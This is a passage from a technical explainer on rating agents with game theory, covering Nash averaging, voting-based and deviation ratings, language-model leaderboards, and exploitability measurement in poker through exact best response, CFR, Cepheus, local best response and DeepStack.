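Now suppose someone adds eight more copies of Zen, and each copy wins half its games against the others. The policy version's average win rate rises from 65 to 93 per cent because nine of its ten opponents are now Zen. The value version's average drops from 55 to 43 per cent, and Zen's rises from 30 to 46, so Zen overtakes the value version without playing any better. Under Nash averaging, the nine copies share Zen's original weight of 0.25, and every rating stays at 0.

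This matters in practice because self-play training produces long series of nearly identical policies. A policy's average score against the others therefore depends partly on how many policies of each kind happened to be saved.

### Policies missing from the table

Nash averaging assigns weights only to the policies it is given, so its results depend on which ones are included. In the Go example, removing any one program leaves a clear winner: the value version without Zen, the policy version without the value version, and Zen without the policy version. The mixture cannot lose on average to any of these three programs, but a fourth might beat it easily, so its score of 0 does not measure its true exploitability.

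Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as its data. They argue that evaluators can safely include everything, since weak or redundant entries do no harm beyond adding games to run. This is an advantage over averages, where every extra entry shifts the ratings, but someone still has to find the strong opponents.

### Hard tasks and majority winners

The method can also rate agents on tasks instead of against one another. One imaginary player chooses an agent, and the other chooses the task on which agents do worst. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games and found that human players tied with the best programs, which had looked better than humans when scores were averaged. They concluded that the set was skewed towards games that suit current programs.

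Lanctot and colleagues object that the imaginary opponent throws away most of the data. In their test with eight Atari agents, only four of the 54 games had any weight, and four agents tied for first. Adding a human and a random player changed which games had weight, and only one of the original four remained. The scores also have to be comparable across games. Raw scores would put all the weight on the skiing game, whose scores are large negative numbers, so the researchers had to rescale every game first.

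One example involves seven prompts for a language model, each scored on five summarising tasks. One prompt beat each of the others on most of the tasks, but Nash averaging gave weight to only two tasks and ranked that prompt last.

This cannot happen when the table holds head-to-head results. If one policy beats every other policy more than half the time, it is the only equilibrium choice, because any mixture containing another policy would lose to it. It gets a rating of 0, and all the others get negative ratings. Nash averaging does better than Elo here. Lanctot and colleagues describe a contest over five sports in which C beats both A and B in three sports, but A beats B in four. Elo gives A and C the same rating because A beats B by a wider margin than C does.

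"Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory" treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and combines the votes with rules from social choice theory, the study of how groups make collective decisions. The paper favours the maximal lottery, which solves the same kind of game as Nash averaging but uses the number of voters who prefer one agent to another as the payoff. Task scores don't need to be rescaled, and the evaluator decides how much each task counts, for example by giving a safety test five votes. However, a vote records only which agent did better, not by how much.

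Which approach is better depends on who chooses the tasks. Someone comparing general-purpose agents has little reason to let a hypothetical enemy pick the two tasks that matter. But when a policy faces a real enemy, that enemy does pick the tasks, so the weighting that Lanctot and colleagues criticise is close to the right one.

### Ties and sudden jumps

A table can have several equilibria, and the choice between them can change the ratings. Suppose A and B draw with each other, while C loses to A by 0.1 and to B by 0.4. Every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium, so C's rating could be anything from −0.1 to −0.4. Balduzzi and colleagues use the same rule as Nash clustering and choose the equilibrium that spreads weight most evenly, called the maximum-entropy equilibrium. It is always unique, and here it gives A and B half the weight each and C a rating of −0.25. The same rule divides Zen's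 weight equally among its copies.

Although the ratings are unique, a small change in one win rate can change them sharply. If the value version had won 49 per cent of its games against Zen, the cycle would remain and all three programs would still be rated 0. If it had won 51 per cent, it would beat both of the others and take all the weight. Zen's rating would be −0.01, and the policy version would drop from joint first to last with −0.2, even though it beats Zen every time. Distinguishing either win rate from 50 per cent takes nearly 10,000 games.

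The Nash rating is a better guide to building a safe mixture than to ranking policies that are close together. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if every payoff in the table is within some amount of its true value, the mixture calculated from those payoffs loses by at most that amount on average to any policy in the table. For example, if every win rate is within two percentage points of the truth, the mixture wins at least 48 per cent of the time against any of those policies.

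It also gives little information about the weaker policies. In the earlier five-policy table, Champion beats everyone, so the other four all get a rating of −1. Nash clustering avoids this by removing the top group and solving again.

### Alpha-Rank and deviation ratings

Alpha-Rank, introduced in 2019, models a population that keeps switching from its current policy to one that does better against it, instead of using an equilibrium. It rates each policy by the share of time the population spends on it in the long run. In the form that researchers usually use, only who beats whom matters. The Go programs would get a third each, since the population would go from the value version to Zen, then to the policy version and back. On the Atari data, Lanctot and colleagues found Alpha-Rank much less severe than Nash averaging, as it gave every game some weight and ranked the agents much as the voting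 rules did.

Nash averaging is also limited to two-player zero-sum games. In games with more players, or with payoffs that don't sum to zero, different equilibria can give different ratings, and the equilibria are hard to find and to choose among. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by using a looser kind of equilibrium.

Deviation ratings are defined using a referee who draws a combination of choices, one for each player, from a distribution that everyone knows. Before the draw, each player decides whether to follow the referee or commit to a fixed choice of its own. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains on average by opting out. A policy's deviation rating is the average change in payoff for a player who opts out of such an equilibrium and plays that policy, so it is never above 0.

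Many distributions satisfy this condition. The method selects one that minimises the largest gain from opting out, fixes the ratings this determines, and repeats for the remaining policies. Each step is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The ratings are unique, and adding copies of a policy does not change them. In two-player zero-sum games, they match the Nash averaging ratings apart from a constant.

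Marris and colleagues tested deviation ratings on language models with a three-player game built from Livebench, a benchmark of 18 tasks. Two players each choose a model and try to outscore the other, while the third chooses a task and is rewarded for a large gap between their scores. Elo and plain averages ranked the models almost identically. Deviation ratings put four leading models from 2024 in joint first place, each strong on a different task: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

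As with other multiplayer equilibria, a high rating does not guarantee good performance in the worst case, because the other players may stop following the referee.

### Rating language models in 2026

Many public rankings of language models come from votes. On the website LMArena, for example, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and the site fits Elo-style ratings to the votes. Votes can form cycles even when every voter is consistent. If one voter ranks three models A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A.

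*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the maximal lottery to LMArena votes. The lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was strongest overall but did noticeably worse with prompts in some languages. The paper also shows how sensitive the lottery is to the mix of voters. In its example, one group prefers model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3, while another group's preferences form a cycle. If the first group casts 49 per cent of the votes, models 1 and 3 each get nearly half the weight, but at 51 per cent model 1 gets all of it.

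The proposed remedy is a lottery over models that maximises the worst result across groups of voters. On the LMArena data, it gave weight to four models and had a better win rate in the least favourable language group.

Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, learn a separate equilibrium for each prompt, task or group of users. They add a penalty for concentrating weight on a few models, which makes the equilibrium unique and stops it from jumping when the payoffs change slightly. The penalty also removes protection against copies, because in its usual form it is smaller when the weight is spread over several identical models. Balduzzi and colleagues had found the same trade-off with a smoothed version of their own equilibrium.

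Games give firmer evidence than votes, since the rules decide who won. *SocialGym* (2026), which tests language models in 18 multi-agent games, checks whether Elo fits its results. It grouped each model's opponents into strong, middling and weak, and the observed win rate was within two percentage points of Elo's prediction in 21 of 25 cases. Rating a model separately against each group changed its rating by only 8 points on average. Cycles seem to matter little in these games at the level of groups, but grouping could hide cases where a model beats one member of a group and loses to another.

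Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, use Elo for chess and an equilibrium rating for Werewolf, an eight-player game in which a few secret werewolves try to deceive the rest. The equilibrium rating comes from *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which extends the clone-proof approach to games with several players. The Werewolf results contained no cycles, and Elo ranked the models in much the same order as the equilibrium rating. The equilibrium rating separated the best models more clearly and showed how much each role contributed. For example, it showed that some otherwise capable models did badly as the Seer, who can secretly learn other players' roles.

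Their poker results show that a model's average winnings can be a poor measure of its head-to-head strength. Each of ten models played 20,000 hands against every other model. Grok 4 came third on average winnings, with 27 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its profit came from heavy wins over weak players such as GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90 per cent of matches.

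GPT-5.2 beat all nine of its opponents, so Nash averaging on match results would give it all the weight and rate every other model only by its results against GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 would then tie, since each won 42 per cent of its matches against GPT-5.2, even though o3 won about 30 big blinds per 100 hands across the whole tournament and Opus about 18.

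## Computing exact best responses in poker

An exact best-response calculation takes the rules of a game and one fixed policy, and finds the most that any opponent could win on average against that policy. Unlike a Nash rating, it needs no list of opponents. Much of the progress on doing this for large games has come from work on heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker.

Each player holds two private cards. Five public cards appear in stages: three together (the flop), then one (the turn), then one more (the river). The players bet before the flop and after each stage, and if nobody gives up, the better hand wins the pot. Two forced bets start the pot, a small blind and a big blind twice its size. In limit poker, the rules fix the size of every bet and cap the number of bets in a round, so a player never has more than three options: fold (give up the hand), call (match the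 opponent's bet) or raise. Researchers give results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g).

### A pass over the game tree

A game tree has a branch for every card that could fall and every action that a player could take. To find a best response, a program walks the tree once:

1. On the way down, it tracks the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to each state. It ignores the responder's own choices, because the responder is free to steer towards any state.
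2. At the end of a hand, it multiplies the payoff by that probability and adds up the results for all the states that the responder cannot tell apart.
3. On the way back up, it adds the values of the branches wherever chance or the opponent acts. Wherever the responder acts, it keeps only the largest value.

The number at the root is the best response's average winnings, and the choices kept along the way are the best response itself.

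For example, suppose the deck is a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. The opponent acts first and either checks or bets another chip. A check ends the hand, and the higher card wins the pot. After a bet, the responder calls or folds. Suppose the opponent always bets with the king and bets with the jack a quarter of the time, and the responder holds the queen.

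When the responder holds the queen, the opponent is equally likely to hold the king or the jack. The opponent always bets the king and bets the jack a quarter of the time, so the responder faces a bet from the king with probability 0.5 and from the jack with probability 0.125. Calling loses two chips to the king and wins two from the jack, for a value of −0.75. Folding loses one chip, for a value of −0.625, so the program folds. The opponent checks with probability 0.375, always with the jack, and the responder then wins one chip. The queen's total value is therefore −0.625 + 0.375 = −0.25. If the opponent bluffed with the jack half the time, calling would be worth −0.5 and folding −0.75, so the program would call.

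The two possible deals form one information set, so the responder has to make one choice for both. A program that picked the better action separately for each card would fold to the king and call the jack. It would calculate a value of −0.25 instead of −0.625 and so overestimate exploitability.

The program repeats the pass from the other seat and averages the two results. It visits each state only once per pass, but Johanson and colleagues put limit hold'em at 9.17 × 10^17 states, so a computer that examined three billion a second would need about ten years. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, later counted 3.16 × 10^17 states in which a player has to act and 5.37 × 10^17 ways for a hand to end.

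### Four shortcuts

In 2011 Johanson and colleagues found ways to finish the best-response calculation in about a day. They reordered the work and removed duplicate steps, neither of which makes the answer less exact.

Johanson and colleagues' main change was to walk a smaller tree, which contains only what both players can see: the bets and the public cards. A player can start with any of 1,326 pairs of private cards. The ordinary pass looks up the opponent's action probabilities again for each hand the responder might hold, even though the opponent cannot see that hand and so acts the same way against all of them. On the public tree, the program passes down a list of probabilities, one for each hand the opponent might hold, and returns a list of values, one for each hand the responder might hold. Each look-up can then be used for up to 1,326 of the responder's hands. Look-ups are slow because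 a policy can fill many gigabytes of disk. The team estimated that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

They also sped up the comparison of final hands. Once all five public cards are out, each player could hold any of 1,081 hands, and comparing every pair takes more than a million steps. The program instead sorts the hands by strength and works up the list, keeping running totals of the probability that the opponent's hand is weaker, equal or stronger. Two players cannot hold the same card, so for each hand the program subtracts the opposing hands that contain either of its cards. Doing this one card at a time subtracts the hand with both cards twice, so the program adds it back once. This method ran 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair.

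The program also saves work by treating suits as interchangeable, since they have no rank in poker. A flop of three hearts is equivalent to the same three cards in spades, so the program solves one version and counts it once for each equivalent. This made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. It works only if the policy being measured also treats equivalent cards alike.

Finally, they divided the work among processors. Seven betting sequences lead to the flop, and there are 1,755 flops that differ by more than a swap of suits, so each seat has 12,285 independent subgames. Each took about four and a half minutes to solve. The 24,570 subgames for both seats took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

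### What the first measurements found

A policy that always folds has an exploitability of 750 mbb/g, because it loses the small blind (500) in half the hands and the big blind (1,000) in the other half. If a policy's exploitability is above 750, its worst opponent wins more from it than from a player who folds every hand. Johanson and colleagues measured 1,163 for always calling and 3,698 for always raising. A poker forum member independently calculated the same figure for always raising. A rule of thumb among professionals is that a strong player should aim to win at least 50.

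They then measured programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, in which Rockhopper ranked first.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 ± 2 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 ± 4 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | n/a |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 ± 6 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 |

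Four of the programs lost fewer than 10 mbb/g to Rockhopper, but their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/g. Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean. The match losses are valid lower bounds on exploitability, but very loose ones. PULPO lost about 9 mbb/g in its match but would lose 399 to a best response.

PULPO, the exploitable program that won the 2010 event for total winnings, was the only program in the table not designed to approximate an equilibrium. It never randomised, and its strategy risked larger losses against a best response in exchange for larger wins against weak opponents.

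### Abstraction and overfitting

The full game was too large to solve in 2010, so most designers solved an abstraction, a smaller game in which a player must act the same way with every hand in a group of similar hands. They then used the solution to play real poker. They expected finer groups to make the policy less exploitable, but earlier work on a toy poker game had found cases where a finer abstraction made it much more exploitable.

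Johanson and colleagues could now check this in a game that people play. They compared four ways of grouping hands. With each, larger abstractions gave less exploitable policies, without the reversals seen in the toy game. The gains shrank as the abstractions grew.

Solving an abstraction takes repeated steps, each of which tends to bring the policy closer to an equilibrium of that abstraction. The researchers measured the policies along the way against best responses in the full game, for two abstractions of equal size. Exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily, even as it kept falling within the abstraction. The researchers compared this to overfitting in machine learning, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

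A likely reason is that the solver defends only against opponents who group hands the same way it does. A real opponent can tell apart two hands that the abstraction treats as the same, so late adjustments that gain a little against the restricted opponent can lose more against the real one. Every measurement inside the abstraction showed progress, so only a best response in the full game could have revealed the problem.

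Training on distorted payoffs sometimes made a policy less exploitable. The University of Alberta's program Polaris, which narrowly beat human professionals in a 2008 match, included a policy trained as if every win paid 7 per cent extra. It was exploitable for 227 mbb/g, compared with 235 for a policy trained on the true payoffs. Johanson and colleagues suggested that the distortion hid some of the errors caused by abstraction, but they had no firm explanation.

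Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, describes a more principled remedy called CFR-BR, which trains the abstract player against an opponent that computes best responses in the full game. It converges on the least exploitable policy that the abstraction can represent. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, report that Alberta's 2011 competition program was exploitable for 106 mbb/g, while CFR-BR found a policy exploitable for 37 mbb/g in the same abstraction.

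### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Many of these programs use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) as their solver. An action's regret is how much more a player would have earned so far by always taking that action instead of following the policies it actually used. Under regret matching, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

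Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts by playing uniformly against the biased policy that throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The player earns 0 on average. Rock would have earned 0, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25, so these are the regrets. Only paper has a positive regret, so the player throws paper next. If the opponent now switches to scissors, the player loses 1, whereas rock would have won 1 and scissors would have tied. Rock's regret rises by 2 and scissors' by 1, giving totals of 2 for rock, 0.25 for paper and 0.75 for scissors. The player's next policy is rock two-thirds of the time, scissors a quarter and paper a twelfth.

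The policies of two such players may cycle indefinitely. But in a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret approaches zero, their policies, averaged over time, approach an equilibrium.

In poker, a player cannot keep a separate regret for every complete policy. Even Leduc poker, with 288 decision points, has more than 10^86 policies that never randomise. CFR instead keeps a regret for each action at each decision point. Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, divide each iteration into four steps:

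1. Go down the tree with both players' current policies and work out the probability of reaching each state.
2. Come back up, adding payoffs, to find the value of every action at every decision point.
3. Add to each action's regret the difference between its value and the value of the current policy at that point.
4. Use regret matching to set the next policy, and add the current one to the running average.

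A CFR pass is almost the same as a best-response pass, except that at a player's own decisions CFR averages the action values according to the current policy, while the best-response pass takes the largest.

The values in step 2 are "counterfactual" because they weight each state only by the probabilities of the cards and the opponent's choices, as if the player had always acted to reach it. CFR can therefore improve a player's decisions in situations that the player's current policy avoids.

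### Cepheus

Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.38 × 10^13 once equivalent suits are merged. That made it about a thousand times larger than any game with hidden information that researchers had solved before. The regrets and the average policy would have filled 262 terabytes. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) explains how the program Cepheus solved the game despite its size.

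Cepheus used a variant called CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero. In the rock-paper-scissors example, scissors would start the second round with a regret of 0 instead of −0.25 and end it with 1 instead of 0.75. Over thousands of iterations, an action that does badly can build up a large negative regret, and ordinary regret matching ignores that action until later gains have cancelled the whole amount. With CFR+, the action is played again as soon as it becomes useful.

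Cepheus also needed far less storage. The researchers rounded the regrets to whole numbers and sorted similar hands next to each other, so the program could predict each value from earlier ones and store only the prediction error. They did not need to store an average policy either, because the current policy was less exploitable than the average. The final run used 10.9 terabytes of disk.

The run used 4,800 processors for 68.5 days, or 900 processor-years. Bowling and colleagues measured the exploitability of the resulting strategy with the 2011 method and found it to be 0.986 mbb/g. The least exploitable program in the 2010 table had scored 135 mbb/g.

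"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" calls the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish Cepheus from a perfect player. Its example is someone who plays the best response to Cepheus for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over 61 million hands has a standard deviation of about 0.64 mbb/g (thousandths of a big blind per game). A player with a true edge of 1.05 mbb/g would still finish behind about one time in 20, and the best response to Cepheus has a slightly smaller edge than that.

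This standard depends on how much one person can play. The imaginary opponent would expect to finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead, and several such players could detect the edge sooner by pooling their results. The researchers calculated the 0.986 figure from the policy instead of estimating it from matches, so it does not depend on how much anyone plays.

The calculation also gave limits on the value of the game to the dealer. Against any opponent, Cepheus wins an average of at least 87.7 mbb/g as the dealer and loses an average of at most 89.7 mbb/g in the other seat. The value therefore lies between these two numbers, which proves the dealer has an advantage.

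Bowling and colleagues then used Cepheus to test older programs. The last row is the CFR-BR policy.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

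A best response would win between 4 and 23 times as much from these programs as Cepheus did. Results against a nearly perfect player can mislead, as they did for Hyperborean 2009. Its designers solved the abstraction in fragments, which allowed much finer groups of hands but removed the guarantee on exploitability. It lost less to Cepheus than the 2008 version did, but a best response would win 174 mbb/g more from it than from the 2008 version.

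Measuring these small losses took a million pairs of hands per program. In each pair, the players swapped seats and replayed the same cards to reduce the effect of luck. Bowling and colleagues calculate that an ordinary match of 100,000 hands would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of 31 mbb/g, which is larger than every loss in the table.

They also let visitors to a website play Cepheus. They ranked players on half of their hands and measured them on the other half, so that lucky streaks did not affect the comparison. Cepheus won 87 mbb/g against the best fifth of these players and 225 mbb/g against the worst fifth.

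### Why no-limit hold'em is out of reach

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet almost any whole number of dollars up to everything they have left. The 2009 competition used blinds of $1 and $2 and gave each player $400. From 2010 it used blinds of $50 and $100 and gave each player $20,000. Players start with 200 big blinds in both games, but the later version allows far more bet sizes. Johanson calculated that the change raised the number of game states from 1.4 × 10^51 to 6.3 × 10^164. Merging equivalent suits leaves about 2.8 × 10^160 decision points in the larger game, and standard CFR would need about 10^138 yottabytes of memory to solve it (one yottabyte is 10^24 bytes).

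The 2011 shortcuts would not help much with no-limit hold'em, because they mostly reduce the computation needed to handle the cards, while the game's greater size comes from the betting. Limit hold'em has 6,378 betting sequences that lead to a decision. The larger no-limit game has about 10^151, and a best-response computation would have to follow all of them.

Designers of no-limit programs therefore relied on abstraction even more heavily. *DeepStack*, the paper on the program of the same name, explains that others had reduced the game's 10^160 situations to about 10^14. An opponent who bets an amount the abstraction omits can lead such a program into situations it never trained on. In limit hold'em, researchers could measure the resulting damage exactly. For full no-limit hold'em, they have used local best response, a test opponent that needs little compute but gives only a lower bound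 on exploitability. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) still uses it.

Even in a small enough game, a policy can also be too slow to measure, because the calculation needs its action probabilities at every decision point. Bowling and colleagues had to leave out the exploitability of PsOpti4, an Alberta program from 2003, for this reason.

Researchers have solved games that have more states than limit hold'em but no hidden information, such as checkers, which a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer solved in 2007. In September 2026, Li and Huang were still citing limit hold'em as the example of an essentially solved game with hidden information. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, write that solvers designed to minimise exploitability typically do not scale to complex sets of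 actions or many players.

Recent exact measurements use smaller games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released programs that calculate exploitability in under two minutes for five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The largest has 29 billion states and 27 million decision points. Limit hold'em is about ten million times larger by both measures. Rudolph and colleagues say exact calculations are rare even for games of this size because they are hard to program, so other researchers use tiny games or matches between programs instead.

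Researchers can solve and measure parts of a no-limit hold'em hand exactly. Li and Huang's GPU solver completes a CFR+ iteration in 0.4 milliseconds for a subgame that starts at the turn and has 83,040 information sets. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) solves abstractions of two turn subgames and measures the resulting policies against exact best responses in the unabstracted subgames. The same kind of check revealed overfitting in 2011.

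*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) calculates exact exploitability for two endgames that start after the last public card, with pots of 5 and 37.5 big blinds. Its betting tree allows only two bet sizes. The figures account for every opponent who uses those sizes, but an opponent who bets a different amount might win more.

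## Local best response and no-limit poker programs

No-limit hold'em is too large for researchers to compute an exact best response, but they can still build one good opponent and measure how much it wins. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) designed such an opponent, called local best response, which needs no training and no copy of the game tree. It looks one action ahead and assumes that nobody bets after that. Its average winnings over ordinary hands against a program are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

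### One decision, step by step

Call the two players the tester, which uses local best response, and the program, whose policy is under test. The tester cannot see the program's private cards, so it keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the program could hold. At the start of a deal, it rules out every hand that contains one of its own cards and treats the other 1,225 as equally likely. Each time it has to act, it follows five steps:

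1. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Multiply each hand's probability by the chance that the program would have taken its latest action with that hand, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
2. Deal every possible combination of the public cards still to come, and find w, the average chance of winning if both players only check and call from now on.
3. Value a call. If the pot holds P and calling costs c, a call is worth w × P − (1 − w) × c. Folding is worth 0, because the chips already in the pot are lost either way.
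4. Value each raise. For a raise of r beyond the call, the program's policy gives the probability f of a fold. Let w′ be the tester's chance of winning against the hands that would stay in. The raise is worth f × P + (1 − f) × (w′ × (P + r) − (1 − w′) × (c + r)).
5. Take the action with the highest value, or fold if no action is worth more than 0.

In an example with invented numbers, all five public cards are out, the pot holds 10 big blinds, and the program bets 5 more. The tester's hand beats only the program's weak hands.

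| Program's hand | Probability before the bet | Chance of betting | Probability after the bet | Folds to a raise of 10 | Folds to a raise of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 100% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Medium | 40% | 30% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Weak | 40% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

Multiplying the second and third columns gives 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, and dividing each by their total of 0.40 gives the fourth column. The pot now holds 15, and a call costs 5. The tester would win 20 per cent of the time, so a call is worth 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 5 = −1.

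A raise of 10 makes the program fold 60 per cent of the time. Every hand that stays in beats the tester's, so the raise is worth 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 15 = 3. A raise of 30 makes the program fold 65 per cent of the time but risks 35 big blinds, so it is worth 0.65 × 15 − 0.35 × 35 = −2.5. The tester therefore bluffs with a raise of 10. The whole profit comes from the program folding strong hands, because the bluff would be worth exactly 0 if it never did so.

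### Why the result is a lower bound

Local best response chooses the tester's actions using estimated values that assume nobody bets again, but the figure it reports is what the tester actually wins over many hands. The tester obeys the rules and never sees the program's cards, so it plays a legal policy, and a best response must win at least as much on average. The assumption about betting is often false, but it can only lower the tester's winnings, so it cannot push the figure above the true exploitability. The figure can still end up too high through luck, because the number of hands is finite.

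Steps 1 and 4 use the program's action probabilities for every hand it might hold, so researchers cannot run the method against a person or against a program that returns only its chosen action. If the tester considers n bet sizes, a hand can take up to 1,326n + 1 times as much computation as normal play. Some programs solve the rest of the hand during play and get the probabilities for all hands at once, which cuts the factor to about n + 1.

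Other programs randomize how they interpret unfamiliar bets, so their exact action probabilities are hard to obtain. Lisý and Bowling estimate these probabilities by averaging many samples of the policy, then let the program draw a new sample to choose its actual action. The tester has no information about that new sample, so the result is still a lower bound on exploitability.

### Four competition programs

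Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition: the 2013 and 2014 versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. All four used a policy computed for an abstraction. In each setting, the tester played 50,000 deals from both seats. The table gives its winnings in mbb/g, with 95 per cent margins between 47 and 152.

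| Tester's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Pot-sized or all-in bets, from the third round | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, from the third round | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

The 56 bet sizes were an all-in bet and 55 others, from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot. When set to wait until the third round, the tester always checked or called before then.

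Lisý and Bowling conclude with 97.5 per cent confidence that each program they tested was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/g, over four times the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand. Yet every match among the top three programs of 2016 was decided by less than 24 mbb/g. Lisý and Bowling could not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, because its developers could not supply it in time. They expected it to be highly exploitable too, because its developers had removed its randomisation to save disk space.

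Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but the tester won less from Act1, which suggests that Act1 was less exploitable. This is not proof, because the tester's winnings are lower bounds on exploitability, and a better tester might win more from Act1 than from Slumbot.

Even a tester that never bet won at least 407 mbb/g from each program. A player who folds whenever calling would cost chips loses only 250 mbb/g to such a tester, because the only bet it faces is the big blind.

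Abstraction can weaken such programs by merging hands and by rounding unfamiliar bets to sizes they know. Schmid attributes the large losses to the rounding. Lisý and Bowling checked this by restricting the tester to bet sizes in Hyperborean's own abstraction, which left nothing to round. The tester still won 4,743 mbb/g from the 2013 version and 4,789 from the 2014 version, so merging hands was enough to cause losses of this size.

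### When the tester misses a weakness

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but used only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot and go all in. *DeepStack* reports that this program took about 14 processor-years to compute and nearly two terabytes to store, even with starting stacks cut to 100 big blinds. For an opponent limited to the same four actions, the researchers could compute a true best response to the program, which won 90 mbb/g, whereas the local best response lost 536 mbb/g.

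With 56 bet sizes from the third round onward, the tester won 2,403 mbb/g from the same program. With only the smallest legal bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and an all-in bet, it won 1,849. When the program rounded bets at random instead of by a fixed rule, the tester's winnings with all 56 sizes fell only to 1,981. Depending on the bets the tester used, this program could therefore look safe or worse than a player who always folds.

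A second kind of failure comes from greedy choices. The best response to a program that always calls is to wait until all the public cards are out, then go all in with any hand that has more than an even chance of winning. This happens in half of the hands, and the best response wins three-quarters of those bets and loses the rest. With stacks of 200 big blinds, it earns 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand.

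The local best response goes all in as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, even if later cards could reverse the odds. It won 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet from the start, 49 when it had to wait until the third round, and the full 50 when it had to wait until the last round.

The competition programs showed the same pattern. With 56 bet sizes, waiting until the third round raised the tester's winnings about eightfold against both versions of Hyperborean and fivefold against Slumbot, but only 1.4-fold against Act1. Large early bets made the programs fold before they put more money in the pot, and committed the tester's own chips before it knew much. More bet sizes did not always help. From the third round on, the tester won 4,020 mbb/g from Slumbot with two bet sizes and 3,763 with 56.

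Waiting no longer helped when Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) repeated the test on a newer version of Slumbot in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*. The local best response, which assumes that nobody bets again, won 1,388 mbb/g against this version. Their own method, which instead estimates what each hand is worth under good play, won 1,774. An opponent trained by reinforcement learning had previously won 1,259.

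### DeepStack

DeepStack, published in 2017 by a team that included Lisý and Bowling, solves a small game each time it has to act instead of storing a complete policy. The small game starts from the actual cards and bets, so DeepStack never has to round an opponent's bet to a preset size. In the first two rounds, the small game stops at the end of the round, and neural networks estimate what each hand is worth beyond that point.

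In late 2016, 33 professional players from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. DeepStack won 492 mbb/g on average, or 486 after a statistical correction for luck. Eleven players finished the requested 3,000 hands, one of them after the four-week deadline, and DeepStack beat ten of the eleven by a statistically significant margin.

The team also ran the local best response against DeepStack, and it lost in every setting:

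| Tester's options | Result against DeepStack (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Fold or call only | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot-sized or all-in bets, from the third round | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes, from the third round | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bet sizes, second round only | −602 ± 214 |

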